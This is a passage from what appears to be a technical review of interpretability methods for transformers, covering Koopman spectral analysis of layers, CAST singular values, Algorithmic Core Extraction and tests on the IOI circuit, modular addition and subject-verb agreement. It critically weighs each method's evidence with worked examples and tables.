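These models could hardly do the synthetic task to begin with, so even a complete failure would lower accuracy by less than five percentage points. The random control can also be unstable. For a larger group of heads in Pythia 1B, one random choice raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight others gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%. Xu could not explain the increase and recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

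Ablating the previous token heads in the three models also reduced induction accuracy to between 0% and 0.3%. This fits the two-step mechanism, but we therefore can't use the ablation to distinguish the heads that match the earlier token from those that prepare the information for them. Xu uses the attention patterns, not the spectral measure, to assign those roles.

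## The eigenvalues of the layer-to-layer map

The measures in the last section describe a single attention head. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for eigenvalues that describe a whole layer. A layer has no eigenvalues of its own because its MLP makes it nonlinear, so they fit a linear map from the activations before the layer to those after it and study the map's spectrum, the set of its eigenvalues. They prove that researchers can recover this spectrum from a sample of text, and then test what it can be used for. They report that several of these tests failed.

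### Turning a layer into a linear map

Dhor and Chen treat depth as time. At a given token position, each layer turns the residual stream x_l into x_(l+1):

x_(l+1) = x_l + u_l + m(x_l + u_l)

Here u_l is what the attention heads add, and m is the MLP, including the normalisation before it. Attention brings in information from other positions, so u_l is treated as an outside input.

To make this linear, they use an idea that the mathematician Bernard Koopman published in 1931, which is to follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. Suppose F turns each state into the next one, and ψ is a function that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator K turns ψ into the function that gives ψ's value one step later:

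(Kψ)(x) = ψ(F(x))

K is linear however complicated F is, because the later value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their later values. K is difficult to work with because there are infinitely many functions to follow.

Sometimes a few functions are enough. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and each step changes them as follows:

p → 0.5p
q → 0.9q + p²

No matrix acting on p and q alone can do this, because of the p² term. But if we follow p² as a third quantity, it simply shrinks to 0.25p² at each step, and the three quantities together change linearly:

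```
p          | 0.5  0    0    |   p
q    →     | 0    0.9  1    | × q
p²         | 0    0    0.25 |   p²
```

The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. Unlike {p, q}, the set {p, q, p²} is closed, which means that each function's value one step later is a linear combination of the functions in the set.

For a transformer, Dhor and Chen choose a list Ψ of N functions and use least squares to find the matrices A and B that best satisfy

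Ψ(x_(l+1)) ≈ AΨ(x_l) + Bu_l

Their functions are the leading principal components of the residual stream and a set of random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of its coordinates. They call the eigenvectors of A modes. A mode grows from one layer to the next if the absolute value of its eigenvalue is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1, and stays about the same size if it is close to 1. Complex eigenvalues correspond to rotation.

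### What the theorem guarantees

If we replace Ψ with TΨ, where T is any invertible matrix, A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore stay the same if we replace the functions in Ψ with others that have the same span, but they can change if the span changes. Reparameterisations inside a head or an MLP also preserve the eigenvalues, because they leave the activations unchanged.

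The second result is about data. If A has eigenvalues λ_k and Â_M is the estimate from M samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

max_k |λ_k(Â_M) − λ_π(k)(A)| ≤ C √((N + log(1/δ)) / M)

Here π is a permutation that matches the estimated eigenvalues to the true ones, since eigenvalues have no natural order. The constant C is larger when the eigenvectors of A are nearly parallel or when some of the functions are nearly redundant. The error shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2), so four times as much data should halve it. Dhor and Chen also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate.

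The theorem assumes that the functions are closed under the layer map, but real lists of functions are only approximately closed. With 32 functions in a middle layer, the fitted map's error in predicting the next layer's values was 30% of the size of those values in GPT-2 small, 18% in Gemma-2-2B and 15% in Qwen3-8B-Base. Approximate closure adds an error to the eigenvalues that doesn't shrink as M grows.

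The theorem also assumes that the attention output is uncorrelated with the functions, but the model computes that output from the same residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the strongest correlation between a combination of the functions and a combination of the attention outputs was 0.82, and in the two larger models it was about 0.95. The fit therefore has to assign the shared variation to either A or B. In Dhor and Chen's main version, A describes how the stream changes when the attention output is held fixed. In an alternative, A also includes the part of the attention output that can be predicted from the stream.

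The spectra of the two versions differed 5.2 to 9.1 times as much as the spectra from two fits of the same version to different data. Dhor and Chen don't think there is a decisive reason to prefer either version. The spectrum depends on a list of functions and a convention about attention as well as on the model, although they call it an intrinsic property of the model.

### How quickly the estimates agree

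Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a pretrained model, so Dhor and Chen measured how well two estimates agree. They split text from WikiText-103 into two halves that shared no documents, fitted A to each half, matched the eigenvalues and recorded the largest difference. They repeated this with increasing amounts of data. If the difference shrinks as M^(−1/2), plotting it against M on logarithmic axes gives a slope of −0.5.

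| Model | Slope with the chosen functions | Slope with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 ± 0.007 | −0.290 ± 0.011 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 ± 0.024 | −0.240 ± 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 ± 0.031 | −0.406 ± 0.030 |

The estimates got closer in every model, but only Qwen3-8B-Base matched the predicted rate. At a slope of −0.286, four times as much data leaves 67% of the difference instead of the predicted 50%. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest difference shrank at the predicted rate, but the median and mean differences shrank more slowly, with slopes of −0.338 and −0.375.

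Dhor and Chen ruled out several explanations for the slow rates in the smaller models, including correlations between samples from the same document. They think the samples were too small for the number of functions. The results for GPT-2 small support this, since the slope was −0.504 with 8 functions and −0.239 with 128. In Qwen3-8B-Base, though, the slope became steeper as they added functions.

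This test measures only sampling error. Both halves use the same functions, so if those functions aren't closed, both estimates can converge to the same wrong eigenvalues. A network with random weights should pass the test too, since least squares gives consistent estimates for almost any pair of related activations. Dhor and Chen report no test on an untrained network.

Recovering the eigenvectors is much harder than recovering the eigenvalues. According to the paper's formulas, the guarantee for GPT-2 small requires about 10 million samples for the eigenvalues and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for the eigenvectors. These figures are rough because the formulas contain unknown constants, but Dhor and Chen used only about 400,000 samples. Explaining what a mode does in the model requires its eigenvector as well as its eigenvalue.

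### Why the modes can be hard to read

Even if we knew the eigenvectors exactly, they might not divide the computation into understandable parts. Consider this matrix:

```
A = | 1   10  |
    | 0   0.9 |
```

The matrix A has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, and its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (100, −1), lie only about 0.6° apart. A turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.9), which is about ten times as long, even though neither eigenvalue exceeds 1. The singular values, 10.09 and 0.089, reveal this stretching because they measure how much A stretches vectors along its singular directions, which are perpendicular to each other.

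To describe (0, 1) in terms of the modes, we have to write

(0, 1) = 100 × (1, 0) − (100, −1)

A vector of length 1 is therefore the sum of two vectors of length 100 that almost cancel. If we remove the second mode to find out what it does, we are left with (100, 0), a hundred times as long as the original vector. A small error in either eigenvector would also change both parts a lot.

A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular. The condition number of the eigenvectors measures how far a matrix is from being normal. It is 1 for a normal matrix and about 200 for the example. Dhor and Chen report 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so the example is not unusually extreme. However, elsewhere the paper gives 53.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base, apparently for the same layer and number of functions.

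From this, Dhor and Chen derive what they call a dissociation between what is identifiable and what is legible. They prove that if the principal components of the fitted system were all eigenvectors of A, A would be normal. This is because principal components are perpendicular, so the eigenvectors would be too. The fitted maps are far from normal, so the modes can't be the same as the principal components.

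This result is weaker than the word "legible" suggests, because it shows only that at least one principal component isn't a mode, not how much the two sets differ in a particular model. Principal components aren't necessarily easy to understand either, so a set of directions could differ from them and still be legible.

Another problem is that the eigenvalues of separate layers don't determine what happens to a mode over several layers. Suppose one layer applies A and the next applies its transpose. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, but the two layers together stretch one direction by a factor of about 102. This problem matters because Dhor and Chen found that neighbouring layers have different spectra.

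*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting a single map across all layers of a trained model for each input topic, so that topics can be compared. But a shared map may describe each layer less well. When Dhor and Chen fitted one map to all layers of GPT-2 small, its relative error on new data was 0.433, compared with 0.263 for separate maps.

### The test on the IOI circuit

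Dhor and Chen compared the modes with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to find out whether the modes correspond to a known mechanism. They used 128 modes at layer 9 and 4,096 prompts, on which the model's average logit difference was 3.23. Because the modes are in the space of functions, Dhor and Chen first fitted a linear map from the functions back to the residual stream. The map's median relative error was 0.231.

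In the first test, they looked for a group of modes that covers the directions in which each class of heads writes, aiming for an alignment of 0.8. Even with 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment was only 0.260 for the name mover heads, 0.311 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.298 for the induction heads. A random 96-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream would be expected to score 0.125. The modes are therefore more closely related to the heads than chance would predict, but a group that includes three-quarters of the modes and still misses most of what the heads write isn't a useful circuit.

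In the second test, they removed directions from the residual stream and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared:

| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modes | 25% | 41% |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Random | at most 7% | at most 7% |

Removing the modes had far more effect than removing random directions, but much less than removing principal components, even though Dhor and Chen had selected the modes for their contribution to the logit difference. Principal components account for the most variation in the activations, so removing them disrupts the model more. Their larger effect therefore doesn't show that they are the right parts of the mechanism. A comparison that removed equal amounts of variation would be fairer.

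The third test was whether the selection is repeatable. Dhor and Chen chose the 16 most important modes separately on different data samples and compared the subspaces the modes span. The median agreement was 0.290, where 1 means identical subspaces. So although the eigenvalues are fairly stable, a researcher with a new sample would pick a largely different "circuit".

### Whether this is enough to reject the modes

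The tests cover one layer of one small model, one circuit and one list of functions. They are enough to reject the claim that an identifiable spectrum automatically gives readable parts, but they don't show that such modes are never readable.

The IOI circuit is also an awkward test for this method because it consists entirely of attention heads, whose outputs enter the equation through Bu, while the modes come from A. In the main version of the method, A mostly describes how the MLP and the residual connection transform the stream after the heads have written to it. The modes might therefore match the heads only weakly even if the method worked perfectly.

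A compiled model would be a better starting point, because researchers know exactly what its MLPs compute. Ordinary patching could also test the theory, which predicts that if we change the functions by δ at one layer and hold the attention output fixed, they will change by Aδ at the next. Dhor and Chen say they haven't yet compared their intervention formulas with the measured effects of patching.

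The low agreement between selected modes is harder to excuse because it is a problem for any explanation that names particular modes, whether or not they match the heads. More data might help, but the estimates above suggest that the guarantee for eigenvectors would need an impossible amount.

### Comparing models by their spectra

If the spectrum captured an algorithm that different networks share, we could use it to tell when two networks work in the same way. Dhor and Chen proposed counting two models as distinct if their eigenvalues differ by more than a single model's eigenvalues differ between two halves of the data.

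They applied the rule to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three versions of Pythia-160M with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The rule classified the models as distinct in all 36 comparisons between model families and all 9 comparisons between Pythia seeds. The closest pair of Pythia seeds differed by 4.64 times the threshold. These 9 comparisons seem to be three pairs of models at three depths, so they all come from three training runs.

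Dhor and Chen blame the threshold, which measures the sampling error for one list of functions. Each model has its own list, and none of the lists is exactly closed. This can create differences between models that more data won't remove. They suggest setting the threshold by comparing models that differ only in their random seeds.

Their explanation may be right, but the seeds may also have learned layer maps with truly different spectra. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the spectra do differ, the eigenvalues describe one training run and not what the runs have in common. (Schiffman, who found matching eigenvalues across three runs, fitted his maps within small subspaces instead.)

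The distances between spectra still contain some information. A randomly chosen seed pair had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen pair from different families with probability 0.75, or 0.84 with a measure less sensitive to single eigenvalues. However, the families also differ in width, depth and training data, so telling them apart is easy.

Even two models with exactly the same eigenvalues could behave differently. The matrix A above has the same eigenvalues as diag(1, 0.9), but adding (0, 1) to the input changes the output of A by (10, 0.9) and the output of diag(1, 0.9) by (0, 0.9). Dhor and Chen state that models with the same eigenvalues would be indistinguishable under simple interventions, but this is true only if we also translate each intervention and output from one model's coordinates into the other's.

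### The tests on sparse autoencoders

Dhor and Chen also use closure to explain a problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Retraining them with a different seed often gives different features. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but it doesn't require the features to be closed under the layer map. They conclude that the instability comes from the objective itself.

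The theorem shows that closure, together with the other conditions, is enough for a stable spectrum. The claim that features without closure must be unstable doesn't follow from this, so it needs separate evidence.

They measured how far different lists of functions were from being closed. Before the comparison, they registered a prediction that the autoencoder's features would be furthest from closure, followed by random directions and then their own functions, with clear gaps in at least 80% of the cells. A cell is one combination of model, number of functions and rule for selecting features. Only 49% of the 75 cells met the criterion.

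The result depended on how they selected features. The autoencoders had between about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the comparison used at most 128 of them. The typical error was 2.05 times that of their own functions when they chose the features that were active most often, but 0.70 times when they chose those with the highest variance, which reverses the predicted order. The prediction therefore holds for the most frequently active features, which researchers are most likely to look at, but not for sparse autoencoders in general.

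An intervention gave better evidence. Dhor and Chen trained new autoencoders on GPT-2 small with a penalty for features that were not closed, while keeping the number of active features at 32:

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from closure | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Difference between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Similarity of features across seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |
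| Share of features ever active | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The penalty made the spectrum 41% more stable, as the theory predicts, but it made the features less stable across seeds. Someone hoping to read the features would want them to be more stable. This result is more direct evidence than the dissociation theorem that a stable spectrum and stable features are different goals.

### The case for the spectrum as a fingerprint

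Dhor and Chen defend the modes by arguing that principal components have an unfair advantage. Principal components are the best directions for describing the activations at one layer, whereas modes are supposed to describe what passes between layers. To test this, they predicted the activations k layers later from a few directions at the current layer. They scored each set of directions on a scale where the best possible set scores 0 and a random subspace scores 1.

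Principal components were ahead by 0.48 when k was 1 but by only 0.12 when k was 9. Their lead shrank at every starting layer, so the advantage does seem to be mainly local. But the modes never did better than principal components. Dhor and Chen also removed the directions at every later layer, to stop the information from being carried forward, and principal components still had the larger effect on the IOI task. The defence explains part of the modes' poor performance but gives no positive reason to use them.

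They therefore offer the spectrum as a fingerprint rather than a readable decomposition. Separating two seeds is then arguably a success, since a fingerprint should distinguish individual models. But the spectrum would also have to stay recognisable when researchers use different text or a reasonable alternative list of functions. Dhor and Chen show that it is stable across samples of the same text collection, while switching between their two conventions for attention already changes it substantially.

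One eigenvalue does seem to match an independent measurement. The residual stream gets longer with depth, so the logarithm of its length was added to the list of functions. The largest eigenvalue was then 1.137 in GPT-2 small, 1.107 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.291 in Qwen3-8B-Base, while the length grew by a measured factor of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326 per layer, respectively. The agreement is close, but the reason for it is unclear. A layer that multiplies the length by 1.111 adds a constant to its logarithm, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. The growth factor would be the eigenvalue for the length itself.

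A fingerprint can be useful even if nobody can interpret it. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear map to each layer of transformers before training and calculated the share of eigenvalues with an absolute value between 0.90 and 1.05. A high share should indicate a risk that training will fail, because layers with many such eigenvalues do little to damp disturbances.

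This share predicted, with an AUROC of 0.995, which training runs would fail. Part of that success could come from distinguishing networks with normalisation layers from networks without them, since the test included both. In runs with high learning rates and no normalisation, a penalty that reshaped the spectrum during training reduced the failure rate from 66.7% to 12.5%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the eigenvalues, because the penalty also changes the weights in other ways.

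Kim and colleagues also discard eigenvalues whose eigenvectors fit the data poorly, and they report the condition number of the eigenvectors, because a map with small eigenvalues can still temporarily amplify a disturbance. Anyone who interprets such eigenvalues could take the same precautions. Their networks were untrained when they computed the spectra, which shows that a spectrum can predict something important without describing a learned mechanism.

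### CAST and the singular values of layers

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also fits a linear map between neighbouring layers, but describes it by its singular values. Singular values stay the same when we rotate the input or output coordinates, but not under every change of basis, so they are invariant under fewer changes than eigenvalues. However, they show how much the map stretches vectors, which may not be clear from the eigenvalues.

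CAST collects the activations H_i and H_(i+1) for many tokens, subtracts their averages, and uses least squares to find the matrix T_i that best predicts H_(i+1) from H_i. It doesn't treat attention as a separate input. Fu and colleagues then calculate six numbers for each layer. The main one is the effective rank, the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest one. A low effective rank suggests that the layer compresses its input into fewer dimensions.

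In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 728 at layer 2, fell to 323 at layer 3, and rose gradually to 756 at the last layer. The rank fell less in Llama and a DeepSeek model. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next token, kept a high rank throughout. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the two types of model, but they tested only one model of RoBERTa's type.

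Fu and colleagues also give each GPT-2 layer a role, such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4. They took these labels from earlier studies rather than from the singular values. Those studies were mainly of BERT, which is bidirectional, like RoBERTa. The spectra therefore provide no independent evidence that layer 3 of GPT-2 analyses syntax.

The validation in the paper is about whether the numbers are stable:

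- Resampling the text 20 times always reproduced the compression in the middle layers.
- Larger samples gave more consistent values.
- The threshold for counting singular values mattered a lot in the middle layers. At layer 3, the effective rank ranged from 64 to 507 depending on the threshold.
- The fitting method mattered too. In one comparison, ordinary least squares gave an average effective rank of 43.9, and ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix, gave 86.8.

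Fu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random Fourier features, the same type of function that Dhor and Chen use. The compression in the middle layers largely disappeared, and the effective rank stayed high throughout. The effective rank rose from 49.3 with 50 features to about 4,725 with 10,000, so it partly reflects how many features the researchers choose. It is hard to call compression a property of the layer when it depends so much on the functions used to describe the layer, though Fu and colleagues see the two analyses as complementary.

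Some of the reported numbers also appear to be wrong. One of the six measures is a Gini coefficient, which should lie between 0 and 1 for singular values, but every Gini coefficient reported for GPT-2 is negative. This is probably because the formula requires values in increasing order, while Fu and colleagues list singular values in decreasing order, which reverses the sign. This error wouldn't affect the effective rank.

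Fu and colleagues report no interventions and no tests on known circuits or untrained networks. A fairly simple intervention could test whether layer 3 compresses its input. If it does, removing the input directions that T_3 shrinks most should have little effect on the layer's output, while removing the same number of directions that T_3 preserves should have a large effect.

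## Subspaces and linear maps that recur across trained models

Dhor and Chen fitted a linear map to everything that passes between two layers, then looked for the parts of it that matter for a task. Schiffman's Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) reverses the order. It first finds a small subspace of the activations that a task depends on, tests the subspace by intervention, and then fits a linear map inside it. Schiffman calls such a subspace an algorithmic core and claims that cores recur across independently trained models whose weights have little in common.

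### How Algorithmic Core Extraction works

The researcher chooses a layer and K outputs that matter for the task, such as the logits of certain words. ACE then has five steps:

1. Run the model on N inputs and collect the activations in a matrix H, with one row of D numbers per input. Subtract the average from each row.
2. For each input, compute the Jacobian, which lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each of the D numbers. Stack the Jacobians in a matrix J.
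3. Compute the singular value decomposition HJ^T = UΣV^T and keep the first r columns of U. The core is the subspace spanned by H^T U_r.
4. Test the core. If P is the projection onto it and h is an activation measured from its average, keeping the core gives Ph, removing it gives h − Ph, and flipping it gives h − 2Ph.
5. Write the activations in core coordinates z, use least squares to find the matrix A that best predicts one state from an earlier one, and inspect A.

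A core is sufficient if the model still does the task with only the core, and necessary if removing the core reduces the model's performance to about chance.

Multiplying H by J^T selects directions that both vary and affect the output. Suppose an activation has three coordinates that vary independently, each affecting a different output:

| Coordinate | Typical variation | Effect per unit | Product |
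| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

ACE picks the second coordinate, whereas principal component analysis would pick the first, which has no effect, and gradients alone would pick the third, which hardly varies. ACE also can't pick a direction along which the activations never vary, such as the dormant one in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

The idea comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a system by keeping only the internal states that inputs can affect and that affect the outputs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) had already combined principal components with Jacobians, but it used Jacobians to the next layer. ACE uses the Jacobians of outputs the researcher chooses, so it has to start from a particular task.

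The product HJ^T doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the activations. If we replace every activation h with Th, for any invertible T, then J becomes JT⁻¹ and the two changes cancel, so the singular values of the product are invariant. The keep and remove tests are invariant under fewer changes. They split the space into the core and everything perpendicular to it, and only rotations preserve right angles in general.

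### A Markov chain with known eigenvalues

The Markov chain is the test with the strongest ground truth. At each step, the chain repeats its current token with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves on to the next of four tokens. Its transition matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.5, and 1, but the 1 only reflects that probabilities sum to one.

In each of three transformers, ACE selected 3 of the 64 dimensions without using any ablation results. Keeping only these dimensions gave 74.8% accuracy, the same as the full model. Removing them reduced accuracy to between 24% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The fitted maps reproduced the complex eigenvalues to two decimal places and gave values between 0.48 and 0.51 for the third eigenvalue.

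The angles between the three cores ranged from 76° to 89°, and their average overlap was about 0.03. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 3/64, or 0.047, so the cores were no closer together than unrelated subspaces. Canonical correlation analysis, which matches directions across two sets of activations, nevertheless gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and at least 0.927.

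Schiffman's controls on twelve transformers make the first two correlations much less impressive, because random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 on them. Only the third correlation clearly separated ACE (0.95) from random subspaces (0.16). In another control, Schiffman chose the three directions that correlate best across seeds, and these were neither sufficient nor necessary, so a direction can recur in every seed even though the task doesn't depend on it.

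Principal components also passed all the tests, because they span almost the same subspace here (overlap above 0.99). The Markov chain therefore tests the idea of a small causal subspace, but not the use of Jacobians to find it.

The matching eigenvalues are also weaker evidence about the mechanism than they seem. The best prediction depends only on the current token, so a network needs just four points in activation space, one for each token, and these span at most three dimensions. If the core only records the current token, the chain's transition probabilities determine the average position of the next point. With enough data, least squares will then return the chain's eigenvalues wherever the four points are, provided they don't lie in a plane.

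The matrix A describes how the data move through the core. The network itself never uses A to compute the next state from the current one, because it reads the next token from its input.

### State transitions in untrained networks

An untrained network is a natural control for this kind of result. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026; X is the author's surname) used one in a test with hidden Markov models. The chain moves between four hidden states, each of which emits one of six symbols, and the transformer sees only the symbols. The symbol usually reveals the state in the easy version, less often in the medium version, and hardly at all in the hard version.

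X grouped the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states on separate data, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. The table gives the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the recovered ones, so lower is better:

| Activations | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
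| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained network, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained and untrained networks do about equally well, and both do far better than the shuffled-label control. The untrained network does well because it passes on information about the symbols it has read, and those symbols closely track the hidden states. Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version.

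X also replaced activations with a cluster's average and measured how far the model's output diverged from the correct distribution for that cluster's state. In the medium version, using the right cluster reduced the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while using a wrong one left it almost unchanged at 0.394. In the hard version, right and wrong clusters gave nearly the same divergence (0.022 and 0.023). The medium version is therefore the only one where the trained network recovers the transitions better than an untrained one and where the right cluster reduces the divergence more than a wrong one.

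X repeated the transition analysis with a second set of transition probabilities, and recovery again got worse as the symbols became less informative. The evidence is limited because it comes from five seeds per version in a single-author preprint, X added the untrained comparison after the main results, and the method requires the number of states to be set in advance. X also tested clusters rather than ACE cores. Even so, the easy version shows that recovering the true dynamics from activations doesn't imply that the network learned them.

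### Rotations in modular addition

Schiffman next trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, averaged the core activations for each answer c, and fitted the linear map that best takes the average for c to the average for c + 1. Before the networks generalised, the map's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. They moved onto the circle at about 800 passes through the data, when test accuracy jumped, as we would expect from the Fourier algorithm. The fitting procedure does not favour rotations, so this is an independent way to find that structure.

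The eigenvalues described rotations across seeds, but their values differed because the frequencies did. They also don't show how a network combines its two inputs, because the map involves only the representation of the answer. Networks using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm could therefore pass this test.

Schiffman tested whether ACE's ranking of directions matters. After 2,000 passes, keeping the first 10 directions was enough to preserve accuracy on average, and removing the first 18 reduced it to about chance. With the directions in random order, it took keeping 44 to preserve accuracy and removing 49 to reduce it to about chance.

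With further training, the cores grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but more had to be removed to destroy performance. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after generalisation, the cores stayed small.

Weight decay produces a larger core because the penalty on squared weights is smaller when the computation is spread over many redundant copies. Suppose the network needs a total signal of 1 and has two equally good frequencies available. Using one gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using both at half strength gives a penalty of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2.

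Schiffman predicted from this that the delay before generalisation would be inversely proportional to weight decay strength and, for large moduli, roughly inversely proportional to the modulus. The measured exponent for weight decay was −0.95, close to the predicted −1, and the modulus results also fitted well. Since a larger modulus comes with more training examples, Schiffman also trained networks on several copies of addition modulo 31. The delay stayed near the value predicted for 31, so the number of examples doesn't explain the modulus's effect.

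The growth is a problem for the idea that a core is an invariant of the function, because networks that all add perfectly can need cores of 15 or 50 dimensions. The late eigenvalues are also hard to interpret. Schiffman reports that the number of rotations approached 26, the maximum for a modulus of 53. But if the 53 averages point in sufficiently independent directions, some matrix maps each one exactly to the next, and that matrix always has all 26 rotations. A lookup table with a separate direction for each answer would therefore give the same result. In a core of 15 dimensions, such a matrix exists only if the averages have a special structure, so the early result is much more informative.

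### One direction for singular and plural

The next task has known right answers but no known mechanism. In "The key to the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "key" and not with the nearer noun. Schiffman tested six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, using the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was" as the output. In every model, ACE found a core with a single dimension. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking plural subjects above singular ones, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal:

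| Model | Unchanged | Core kept | Core removed | Core flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also flipped the direction while the models generated text, adjusting the strength at each word, and GPT-2 medium produced "all men is created equal". The errors also occurred with "has" and "have", which weren't used to find the direction.

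The results in the other two columns are less clear-cut. Every model scored higher with only the core than it normally does, so keeping only the core removes whatever causes the model's usual mistakes. As with circuits that outperform their model, this is evidence against the core being a full explanation of the behaviour. Removing the core pushed the scores well below chance, so the remaining activations still contain information that favours the wrong verb. That information probably comes from the second noun, which always has the opposite grammatical number to the first in these sentences.

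The cores also lie late in the models, at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1 and closer to the end in the others. A direction there could just represent the choice of a plural verb, so finding it explains little about how the model identifies "key" as the subject.

Schiffman compared the core with simpler choices. The direction along which the output matrix separates the verbs was sufficient but not necessary, so the core differs from it. The difference between the average activations for plural and singular sentences, which researchers already use to steer models, was much closer to the core, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Schiffman proves that ACE reduces to this difference in a simple case with two classes and a linear output.

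Positions along the core correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models of different families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number. This control was needed because any two directions that track singular and plural will correlate on the same sentences.

### Two connected subspaces for the IOI task

For the IOI task, Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, as in "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to". In all six models, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was sufficient, and flipping it reversed the answer almost every time. But removing it left the AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00. A researcher who tested only sufficiency and flipping would have concluded that the whole computation passes through this subspace.

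Schiffman then looked for cores at the repeated name and the last token. The smallest pairs of cores that passed the keep, flip and remove tests had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the residual stream's width. Schiffman had set these sizes by ablation, so the fair test is on new sentences and names, where keeping both cores gave an AUROC above 0.99 and flipping either one gave one below 0.07.

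The most interesting step is the map between the two cores. Schiffman fitted a matrix A that predicts the difference between two prompts at the last token from their difference at the repeated name, using only ordinary activations. Schiffman then replaced the first core's state with its state on the partner prompt and checked how much of the resulting change in the second core A had predicted. In the last column, the matrix comes from each of the other five models in turn, and the figures are averages:

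| Model | Dimensions (repeated name + last token) | AUROC, both removed, new prompts | Change predicted by own map | Change predicted by other models' maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 14 + 2 | 0.61 | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 medium | 12 + 37 | 0.53 | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 large | 24 + 38 | 0.60 | 74% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 + 35 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 64 + 79 | 0.69 | 83% | 59% |
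| Qwen2.5 32B | 60 + 48 | 0.68 | 79% | 51% |

On average, a model's own map predicted 77% of the change, and a map from another model predicted 60%. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs predicted almost none of it. This is better evidence than a good fit, because A was tested on an intervention that was not used to fit it.

The cores are not quite complete. With the cores removed, the AUROC on new prompts stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 in the three largest models, so some information about the right name lies outside them.

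Removal is a more demanding test than sufficiency because only removal distinguishes ACE from principal components. On the prompts used for extraction, keeping the same number of principal components gave AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, practically the same as ACE. Removal left AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.55 for ACE and 0.64 to 1.00 for principal components. Part of that gap arises because Schiffman chose the sizes so that ACE would pass. But the gap persisted on Wang and colleagues' original prompts in the three GPT-2 models, where removal gave 0.52 to 0.55 for ACE and 0.70 to 0.92 for principal components. Removing random subspaces had no effect.

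In another experiment on the first core, Schiffman tried to reverse the answer by adding two vectors, one for the difference between the two names and one for the average remaining difference between partner prompts. Adding both reversed the answer in all six models, but neither vector did so reliably alone. This suggests that the core holds the name and a mark of repetition separately.

Schiffman doesn't report comparing this result with the 26 heads of the known circuit, in which the signal from the repeated name mainly concerns a position. We therefore don't know whether the S-inhibition heads read from the first core, or whether removing that core changes where the name mover heads attend. ACE shows where the information is and how a change in one place affects another, but not which heads move the information.

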